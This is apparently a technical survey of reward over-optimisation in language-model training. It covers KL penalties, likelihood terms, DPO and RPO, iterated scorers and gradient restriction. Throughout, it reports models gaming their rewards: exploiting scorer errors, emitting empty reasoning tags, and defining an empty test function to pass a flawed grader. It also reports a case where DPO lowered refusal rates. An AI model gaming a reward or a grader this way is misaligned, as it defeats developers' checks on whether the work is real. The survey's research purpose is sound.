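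A developer can also collect new comparisons as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new scorer for each, the final gold score should be $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,b\,d$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,b\,d$.

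Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, but some over-optimisation remained under every method they tried. Most methods gained little after the third round.

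The best results came from training each new scorer on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The last scorer had four times as many comparisons as the first, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data rather than newer data. However, scorers trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also gave much better results than the first round's scorer, so newer data evidently helped even when the amount was the same.

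In making the prediction, Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues where the last one stopped, but Wolf and colleagues got their best results by returning the generator to its starting point each round. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, partly because their output had lost variety, and a better scorer cannot reinforce good text that the generator no longer writes.

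Retraining the scorer may also do harm. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the generator's output determines what the next scorer learns from. They show that a generator trained without accounting for this influence can settle into exploiting an error that retraining then reinforces. In small experiments, this was most likely when the scorer was too simple to represent true quality. Wolf and colleagues saw improvement on average, so such reinforcement seems to be a risk under certain conditions rather than the normal outcome.

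### The KL penalty and its optimum

The KL penalty changes the reward for each sampled text. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used,

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

A text that is 100 times as probable under the generator as under the reference model receives a penalty of 4.6β. A text that has become less probable receives a bonus, but the average penalty over the generator's samples is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to keep the generator from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its texts similar to those the scorer was trained on.

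Khalifa and colleagues trace this use of the penalty to work from 2017 and 2019. They explain that open-ended generation often has no reference texts to train on, so the pretrained model serves as the standard of fluency. The lack of reference texts must be a large part of why the penalty replaced the likelihood term. A dataset for headline generation includes reference headlines, but a developer building a chat assistant may have millions of prompts and good answers to only a few of them.

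The objective has an exact optimum. Putting both parts under one logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The generator can change only the last KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this proof and notes that texts with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

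Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million texts, and the exploit scores 0.5 more than any other text. At the optimum, the odds of the exploit against normal text are $10^{-6} \times e^{0.5/\beta}$. The odds are even when $\beta = 0.5 / \ln 10^6$, or about 0.036.

| β | Exploit's share of the output at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.036 | 52% |
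| 0.03 | 95% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 looks harmless, but a slightly larger reduction after that lets the exploit dominate the output. The change is almost as abrupt as the likelihood term's sharp threshold for text people never write, although it has no such threshold itself.

In general, the critical β is the exploit's lead divided by $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the exploit's probability under the reference model. The lead matters much more than the rarity. Making the exploit a million times rarer only halves the critical β, to 0.018, whereas raising the lead from 0.5 to 5 increases it tenfold. A family of exploits is also more dangerous than a single one. If a thousand different texts share the same flaw and each has a probability of one in a million, their combined probability is one in a thousand, and the critical β doubles to 0.072.

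Scorers trained on preferences can produce much larger score gaps. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers. With β at 0.05, that gap would offset the penalty on 520 nats, or about 45 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. However, ordinary training might never find such a text.

### Comparing the two guards

Both guards limit how far the generator can move, but they measure different things.

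| | Likelihood term | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Human-written texts for the task | Prompts and a frozen copy of the generator |
| Text it is measured on | Human text | The generator's own samples |
| Charge for nonsense | Only for the probability taken from human text | Larger for text the reference model finds less probable |
| Charge for dropping a kind of text | Can grow without limit | Small if that kind was uncommon |
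| Standard for the generator | The human texts, good or bad | The reference model, faults included |

The third row shows the KL penalty's main advantage, which is that it grows as the nonsense becomes less likely under the reference model. If nonsense makes up 10% of the output, the likelihood loss rises by about 0.11 nats, however strange the nonsense is. The KL divergence from the reference model rises by 1.06 nats if the reference model writes that nonsense once in a million texts, and by 2.44 nats if it does so once in a trillion.

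Measuring the penalty on the generator's own samples also covers contexts that teacher forcing misses. If the generator writes "rain message", the penalty still acts on the next word. But the penalty is only as good as the reference model's prediction of that word, and language models tend to continue a repetition once it has begun. If the reference model gives a third "message" a probability of 0.5 after two of them, the generator can write it with certainty for a penalty of only 0.7β. This may be one reason Pang and colleagues still found repetitive translations under a stronger penalty.

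The fourth row favours the likelihood term. If the generator stops writing something that made up 1% of the reference model's output, and spreads that probability evenly over the rest, the KL rises by only 0.01 nats.

The KL penalty protects least against bad texts that the reference model already writes often. If the reference model writes a certain bad text 10% of the time, and the scorer gives that text a lead of 0.5, the text makes up about half the output once β falls to 0.23, over six times the value for the one-in-a-million exploit. The penalty also penalises the generator for losing the reference model's bad habits. A likelihood term keeps pulling the generator towards the human texts even if it started badly, which is useful as long as those texts are good.

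Like the likelihood term, the KL penalty does not distinguish improvements from exploits. It penalises an excellent answer and an exploit equally if they are equally improbable under the reference model.

### Does the penalty improve the trade-off?

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their experiments because it had not helped. When they varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL from the starting generator was the same with any penalty or none. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, as stopping early would have done.

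At a given KL distance, the penalised generators received more reward from the small scorer than the unpenalised ones, but their gold score was no higher. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores.

This is the best direct evidence against the penalty, but Gao and colleagues warn that it could depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), also limits how much the generator can change in each update, so the runs without a KL penalty were still constrained. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

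Even if the result holds generally, a penalty that works like early stopping is still useful. Stiennon and colleagues varied its strength to choose points along the curve, from training that helped to training that produced the template about dudes and hobbies. But finding the right point requires an independent measure of quality, just as choosing λ does.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while its output is no better than before.

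The proof slightly raises the probability of an extreme event. Suppose that the reference model's texts score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A score above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. A generator that produces such a text once in every 100,000 texts, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats.

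With a lighter tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 10 nats, and choosing an even higher score would not reduce that amount.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal generator's true quality indefinitely. The over-optimisation curve contradicts this, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality. For example, a scorer that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, which also affects quality.

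They also examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. An adversarial search on the larger model found no text that raised the reward enough to justify the added KL divergence. Generating the best text from that search 1% of the time would have increased the divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. Their proof also shows only that harmful generators exist, and they think training is more likely to produce other generators. Limiting the range of the reward rules out this failure, so a classifier that scores between 0 and 1 is safe from it, but such a classifier can still be exploited in ordinary ways, as the headline that scored 0.99996 showed.

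*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* defends the penalty, although it appeared two years before this objection. It interprets the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about which texts to write, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the scorer, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. β therefore determines how much to trust the scorer. A β of 0.036 places a great deal of trust in it, since a lead of only 0.5 counts as evidence of a million to one.

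The paper argues that training works because it keeps the model close to a sensible target distribution, and that the reward alone is not enough. Reinforcement learning with no KL term leads to degenerate text, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which uses the forward KL to approach a similar target, works well without being reinforcement learning in the usual sense. This is a good reason to have a target distribution, but it doesn't answer Kwa and colleagues. The paper accepts that generators can exploit a scorer's errors, and a correct update on false evidence still gives a wrong belief. Heavy-tailed errors would be overwhelmingly strong false evidence.

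### Reasoning models without the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement-learning system, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The system also uses a rule instead of a learned scorer, giving a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 if it doesn't.

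The two choices go together because, when a program can check the answer reliably, unusual text cannot earn a high reward just by being unfamiliar, so the KL penalty is less necessary. Letting the model drift as freely from its original distribution would be much riskier with a learned scorer.

Dropping the penalty does not always work, even when answers can be checked. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about spatial relationships easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. Under the formula for the optimum, such a small coefficient should hardly matter, since a one-point advantage in reward would outweigh a disadvantage of 10,000 nats in log-probability under the reference model. The penalty probably helped by steadying the training updates, much as the likelihood term protected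 Bosselut and colleagues' recipes from a noisy reward.

The KL penalty did not prevent reward exploitation in that project. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty, so the researchers added a reward for length. Some of its later outputs simply contained extra pairs of empty tags.

Training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even when the reward is correct. Dymetman describes a common pattern in which a reasoning model's first answer is right more often after training, but the chance that at least one of many attempts is right declines, sometimes to below that of the original model. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, a generator that always writes the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that writes hundreds of different correct solutions, so without a KL penalty nothing in the objective favours variety.

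In theory, even a very weak penalty is enough to preserve the mix of correct answers, because the optimum then approaches the reference model with only its wrong answers removed. A real generator can only approximate that optimum, and Dymetman shows how the approximation can go wrong. In a small example with five possible outputs, one candidate generator is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original mix of correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. At any β below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective.

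## Likelihood terms in the training of large language models

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on an objective with both a KL penalty and a likelihood term. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says the KL penalty was there "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", while the likelihood term was meant to fix drops in performance on public benchmarks.

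### The pretraining mix in InstructGPT

OpenAI started from GPT-3, fine-tuned it on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on human comparisons. It then used PPO to raise the reward on 31,000 prompts from customers. People preferred the result to GPT-3, but it did worse on several standard tests, especially the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added the pretraining loss to the objective and named the method PPO-ptx. The generator then maximises

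$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

where $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ is the weight on the likelihood term.

In the headline and summary experiments, the likelihood term trained the generator on human answers to the same task. Here it trains the generator on passages of internet text, with no prompt. This helps preserve general abilities, but if PPO taught the generator to open every answer with flattery, training on a passage about rivers would do little to correct that.

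The results fit this reading. Adding the pretraining mix made little difference to labellers' preferences, and on prompts written for GPT-3, the larger models trained with the mix (PPO-ptx) did slightly worse than those trained without it. The mix recovered much of the loss on the benchmarks, and in several cases the model surpassed GPT-3. OpenAI found the mix more effective than strengthening the KL penalty, plausibly because the penalty was measured on answers to customers' prompts and so had little effect on how the model handled reading-comprehension passages.

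This comparison can't show whether the pretraining mix limits reward exploitation, because both versions had a KL penalty, which may have left little exploitation for the likelihood term to prevent. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), a paper on forgetting in reasoning models, still describes the two terms much as OpenAI did. It lists PPO-ptx among methods for preserving capabilities and presents the KL penalty as a way to stabilise training and curb over-optimisation.

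### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also used a likelihood term to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this term the PTX loss. Moonshot applied it to hand-selected, high-quality samples to keep the model from forgetting valuable data during reinforcement learning and from overfitting to a limited set of training tasks. The company says that the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains, but gives neither its weight nor a comparison with a run without it.

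Hand-selected samples might limit exploitation better than passages of internet text if they include good answers to similar prompts. Moonshot does not claim this benefit, and its measures against exploitation act on the scorer. K2 judged pairs of its own answers against written criteria, some of which were designed to eliminate reward hacking. Moonshot also checked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed the instructions. It kept updating the judge with results from tasks whose answers a program could verify.

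The PTX loss may nevertheless matter more in K2 than in InstructGPT, because K2's main objective has no fixed reference model. Its loss for a response is

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous version of the generator, which wrote the response. The coefficient τ limits how far the generator moves from that version. But $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves along with training, so the model can still drift far from its starting point, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. Of the terms Moonshot describes, only the PTX loss ties the generator to something fixed.

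The objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) has no likelihood term. It again penalises movement away from the previous generator, and it ignores the gradient for any token whose probability has changed too much. Moonshot says it used several alternative sets of grading criteria to limit reward hacking. It doesn't explain why the PTX loss is absent, so we can't tell whether it had stopped helping.

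Kimi K3 was released in July 2026. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. Training the domains separately should reduce the risk that learning one erases another. It would not remove exploits, because a student model can also learn them from its teachers.

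### How much does reinforcement learning forget?

The original reason for the pretraining mix may also have weakened. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy on the new task. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. Fine-tuning a model on text written by one trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had. The training text therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the loss function does.

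In ordinary fine-tuning, the likelihood loss covers only the new text, so its "mass-covering" label does not imply that the model will retain what it learned earlier. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) studied forgetting with simple bell-curve distributions. Likelihood training could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the starting distribution had a single peak, but reinforcement learning was more robust when there were several, which the paper describes as closer to a language model.

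Replaying old text during training can help a model keep its old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. At the optimum of likelihood training, the share of old behaviour is zero if all the training data are new, and 10% if 10% of the data are old. For the reverse-KL form of reinforcement learning, replay with suitable weights leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it keeps old examples in the training batches, so the model doesn't lose old behaviour through chance gaps in sampling.

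Too much supervised training can also undo what a model has learned from the reward. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed the parameters much more than reinforcement learning did, in every layer, and suggests that the larger changes overwrite the smaller ones. It measured the two methods separately. In a mixed objective, a small weight on the likelihood term can limit the size of its updates.

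### Direct preference optimisation

The clearest theoretical argument that a likelihood term limits over-optimisation, as opposed to forgetting, comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a generator on human comparisons without a separate scorer and without sampling new text. It uses the formula for the KL optimum in reverse. Any generator π that can write the same texts as the reference model is the optimum for the reward

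$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{Z(x)\, \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so the trainer can substitute this expression into the reward model's preference loss. $Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

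The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.1. If the preferred answer falls to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.0001, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.49, although the generator now writes the preferred answer a tenth as often. The 19% of probability that the two answers lost has gone to other answers, which the comparison doesn't cover.

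In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) use a small example to show how bad those other answers can be. It has three possible responses and one comparison, in which a person preferred *a* to *b*.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| A solution that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
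| Solution with a likelihood term on *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever *b* has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between *a* and *c*. The solution in the table gives half the probability to *c*, the worst response, and its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model. By the reward formula, this solution corresponds to a reward model that scores *c* above *a* (1.61β against 0.11β, before adding the shared constant). No comparison involves *c*, so the data provide no evidence against this ranking.

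The example shows what the loss allows, not necessarily what training would produce. If the generator stored a separate raw score for each response, the DPO update would raise the score of *a*, lower that of *b* and leave that of *c* unchanged, so *a* would become more probable relative to *c*. In a real generator, the responses share parameters, so the update can change their scores in other ways. Liu and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses did fall substantially during DPO training.

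### From a pessimistic reward to a likelihood loss

A finite set of comparisons leaves many reward models that fit about equally well but disagree about unfamiliar text. The usual method picks one and trusts it everywhere. Liu and colleagues instead look for the generator that does best when the reward model is chosen against it:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_{\text{RM}}(r) \Big\}$$

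Here $y$ comes from the generator and $y_0$ from a baseline set of responses. $L_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's loss on the comparisons, and η determines how much worse the minimisation may fit them to lower the generator's reward. If the generator produces *c* more often in the example, the minimisation can lower the score of *c* without worsening the fit, but lowering the score of *a* relative to *b* would worsen it. The baseline reward is subtracted because the comparisons only provide information about differences between scores.

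This looks expensive to compute, but three steps reduce it to a simple loss.

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. Under certain conditions on the reward models, this doesn't change the value, and the KL term ensures that the generator found this way also solves the original problem.
2. Solve for the generator. For a fixed reward model, the best generator is the KL optimum, and its reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta \log Z$. The trainer then has to minimise $\eta\, \mathbb{E}[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_0)] + L_{\text{RM}}(r)$ over reward models.
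3. Replace the reward with the generator, as in DPO. The first part becomes $-\eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y_0 \mid x)]$ plus a constant, and $L_{\text{RM}}$ becomes the DPO loss.

The result, which Liu and colleagues call regularised preference optimisation (RPO), is

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\right]$$

If the baseline responses are the ones people preferred, the extra term is the ordinary likelihood loss on those responses.

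In the second step, $\beta \log Z$ is a soft version of the highest reward among the texts the reference model can write. The difference $\beta \log Z - r(x,y_0)$ is therefore large when a reward model scores some other text far above the preferred responses. An exploit needs such a lead, and through this difference the likelihood loss penalises reward models that would provide it.

Liu and colleagues also compare the gradients. For a given pair, β affects the size of the DPO update, while the likelihood term can change its direction. They set η to 0.005 in their experiments, so by the formula the likelihood gradient starts with a hundredth of the weight of the DPO gradient. The DPO gradient shrinks as the generator learns a comparison, and the two weights become equal when the preferred response leads by about 5.3 points of implied reward. In the three-response example, the DPO gradient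 vanishes when the probability of *b* reaches zero, but the likelihood term can still move probability from *c* to *a*.

### What the theorem requires

Liu and colleagues prove that the gap in true reward between their generator and any competitor shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, as long as the comparisons cover the competitor's responses well. The comparisons don't have to cover bad responses, which matters because nobody can collect examples of every possible exploit.

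The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of reward models under consideration. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires that class to be sufficiently regular. The class of linear reward models qualifies, but the class that a particular neural network can represent may not. The generator must produce only texts that the reference model can produce. The KL term is also necessary, because without it β is zero, the likelihood term has no weight, and the formula that turns rewards into generators no longer works.

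The guarantee is also weak at realistic dataset sizes, because the bound contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. If scores run from 0 to 5, that factor is about 22,000. Even with the most favourable coverage and an unrealistically simple class of reward models, it would then take more than 7 million comparisons for the bound to fall below the largest possible gap. The theorem is more useful for explaining how the likelihood term can help than for predicting the result of a particular training run. It also sets η in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the term should matter less as comparisons accumulate and the reward models can differ less.

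The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient training against a frozen classifier, such as the sensationalism scorer of Xu and colleagues. The protection comes from minimising over many reward models, which can lower the high scores of unfamiliar text. A frozen classifier is a single reward model, so the minimisation has no effect. This leaves ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty, and no likelihood term appears in the derivation. The third step also fails, because the classifier's scores don't change with the generator.

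A trainer can still add a likelihood term by hand, as Xu and colleagues did, but the theorem then does not guarantee how well it works. Their experiment also had no KL term, and a scorer given only the headline could not have represented a true reward that included relevance.

### The experiments with RPO

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with and without the likelihood term on two chat models with around 7 billion parameters, keeping the other settings the same. One model was built on Mistral and trained on comparisons for about 60,000 prompts. The other was built on Gemma and trained on a smaller mixture of datasets. GPT-4 judged the results on every measure.

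| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the starting model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO outperforms DPO in every comparison, mostly by small margins. In head-to-head comparisons, it won 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma, but each figure is based on only 150 examples, so the margin of error is about 8 points. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length reduces the Mistral model's gain from 3.7 points to 2.1, which suggests that longer answers account for some of the gain.

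The probability of preferred responses was notably higher with RPO. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of less over-optimisation, but the likelihood loss trains the generator to make those responses more probable, so the increase would be expected even if the answers were no better. A stronger test would track human judgements over the course of training to see whether the quality of DPO's answers peaks and then falls while the quality of RPO's does not.

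### Where the term helps and where it falls short

Other developers have added the same term to DPO. Meta did so for Llama 3 in 2024, with a weight of 0.2 on the likelihood of preferred responses. It reported that the term helped preserve the desired formatting and kept the probability of those responses from falling.

The 2024 paper *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* reports a larger effect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several solutions to each school mathematics problem, and each training pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% with the likelihood term, but only to 61.8% without it. The known correct answers determined which solution was preferred, so there was no learned scorer to exploit. The gain therefore shows that the term can fix a weakness of the DPO loss, not that it limits the effects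 of a faulty scorer.

Razin and colleagues found a more serious version of that weakness in *Unintentional Unalignment*, also from 2024. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of responses to unsafe requests, with refusals preferred, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many pairs both responses were refusals. The model represents them in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other, and the lost probability went to harmful answers.

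Adding a likelihood term was less effective than removing the pairs whose responses were too similar, which makes sense given how the loss works. In such a pair, the likelihood term raises the probability of the preferred refusal while the comparison lowers the probability of a nearly identical one, so the two updates conflict unless the pair is removed.

### Restricting updates with supervised data

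A likelihood term adds a second force to training, which a strong enough reward can outweigh. Supervised data can instead determine which updates are allowed at all. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call their version trusted-direction gradient alignment. It works as follows:

1. The trainer runs a small number of supervised steps on clean data and records how each weight matrix changes.
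2. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ranked by size, identifies the main directions of that change. The trainer keeps the top 1, 5 or 10.
3. During reinforcement learning, the trainer projects every gradient onto those directions, gives the larger ones more weight, and discards the rest.

The idea came from comparing a clean training run with one in which the model exploited its reward. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed much the same in the clean run, with an average similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average was about 0.2 lower in the exploiting run, and similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

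Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
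| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, top 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, top 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, top 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was earning nearly the full reward through the loophole within about 50 steps. All the runs had a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001. The other two baselines, which smooth the training updates or favour solutions that tolerate small parameter changes, only delayed the collapse.

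The results after two epochs may make the new method look slightly better than it is. Two epochs are about 190 steps, based on the stated batch settings, and Deng and colleagues say that the versions with 5 and 10 directions stayed free of exploitation until step 200. Only the version with one direction stayed free of it for the full 400 steps. They describe the work as preliminary. It also has no run that adds the same clean data to the objective as a likelihood term, so it doesn't show whether restricting the directions works better than adding that term. Projection also can't block an exploit that the model can learn within the trusted directions.

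In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems under an instruction to act as a programmer. A flaw in the grader let the model earn full marks by defining its own empty test function. To address this, they penalized the model's KL divergence from the original model on responses given without the programmer instruction. The table gives results with the instruction.

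| Training | Accuracy | Responses that exploit the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| With the KL penalty applied without the instruction | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the exploitation, but the ordinary one also seems to have prevented much of the useful learning. The difference in accuracy is uncertain, because results varied by several points between runs. The researchers suggest that exploits become rarer under every instruction when the model keeps its original default behaviour, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to reward them.

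One study tested a likelihood term only in supervised fine-tuning, on training examples that demonstrated reward hacking. The term trained the model to reproduce responses that the original model had written under its default settings. This limited the spread of reward hacking to instructions not used in training, where the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions that exploited visible test cases was 69.5% without the term and 9.2% with it. It did not stop the model from learning the behavior under the training instruction, where the rate rose from 69.0% to 85.1%.

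Likelihood training can also repair a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. *IR³* (2026) estimates which parts of a model's implied reward come from exploits. One of its four proposed remedies selects responses that score well on the legitimate parts and poorly on the exploits, then fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary likelihood loss. This relies on the model still producing some such responses. It also relies on correctly separating the legitimate parts of the reward from the exploits, so the choice of texts again depends on a scorer.

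## Repairing the scorer

A likelihood term limits how far the generator moves towards an overrated text, but the scorer still overrates that text. Critics can therefore argue that the term treats only the symptom and prevents some real improvements. This loss is greatest where human references are few or poor.

The earlier formula for an unrestricted generator quantifies this. Suppose all human text gets the same score, an exploit outscores it by 0.5, and an excellent new kind of text outscores it by 0.3. The exploit stays out of the output only if λ is at most 0.67, but even without the exploit, the excellent text would appear only if λ were above 0.77. Now suppose a better scorer cuts the exploit's advantage to 0.1. At λ = 0.9, the exploit disappears and the excellent text makes up 63% of the output.

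The usual reply is that every scorer has errors, and a developer can repair an error only after finding it, or at least collecting data that expose it. Bukharin and colleagues used attacks to find serious errors in three of the best reward models of their time. A likelihood term works even when nobody knows which error the generator will exploit.

Both sides have a point, and the formulas suggest that their approaches complement each other. The weight a likelihood term or KL penalty needs, relative to the reward, is proportional to the exploit's lead in score. Halving that lead halves the weight needed, so even a partial repair of the scorer lets a developer use a smaller weight.

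### Fresh labels on the generator's own output

The most direct repair is relabelling. People judge the generator's latest texts, and the developer retrains the scorer on their judgements, so its training data now includes text that was previously off-support. A flaw that appears in one in 2,000 texts in the original dataset is easy to miss, but if the generator now puts it into 85% of its output, about 85 of every 100 newly labelled texts will contain it.

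Relabelling cannot correct a mistake the annotators keep making, and it covers only exploits the generator already writes. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds helped but left some over-optimisation.

Gauthier and colleagues, who warned that retraining can reinforce an error, also work out what a generator would maximise if training took its influence on the next scorer into account:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \bar g \cdot I(x,y)$$

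Here $I(x,y)$ is how the scorer's parameters would change with a little extra training on text $y$, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most raises the generator's average reward. If the scorer learns by minimising squared error, a simplified version of the second term is $-(r-U)\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$, where $U$ is true quality and the gradient is with respect to the scorer's parameters. This term is negative for overrated texts and positive for underrated ones. Ordinary training uses only $r$, so the generator keeps moving towards overrated text even though the next round of labels will lower that text's score.

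Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a toy problem where the "text" was a point in ten-dimensional space and true quality peaked at one spot. A small network learned to predict quality from five new samples per round and a store of 50. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away. Training with the correction reached the peak, but it used the true quality, which a real developer doesn't have.

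The paper describes a second failure, in which retraining corrects an error, but by then the generator is exploiting a new one. This is more plausible than reinforcement when the labels are accurate.

The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another language model to supply the labels. A third model judged answers to 817 questions designed to elicit false beliefs. Excluding ties, the corrected training beat ordinary retraining 63.2% of the time when the correction used the labelling model's preferences, and 54.6% of the time when it estimated the scorer's errors from changes in the scorer's output since the last update. These results suggest that the correction helps, but they don't show that ordinary retraining had collapsed, because the test only compared the methods with each other.

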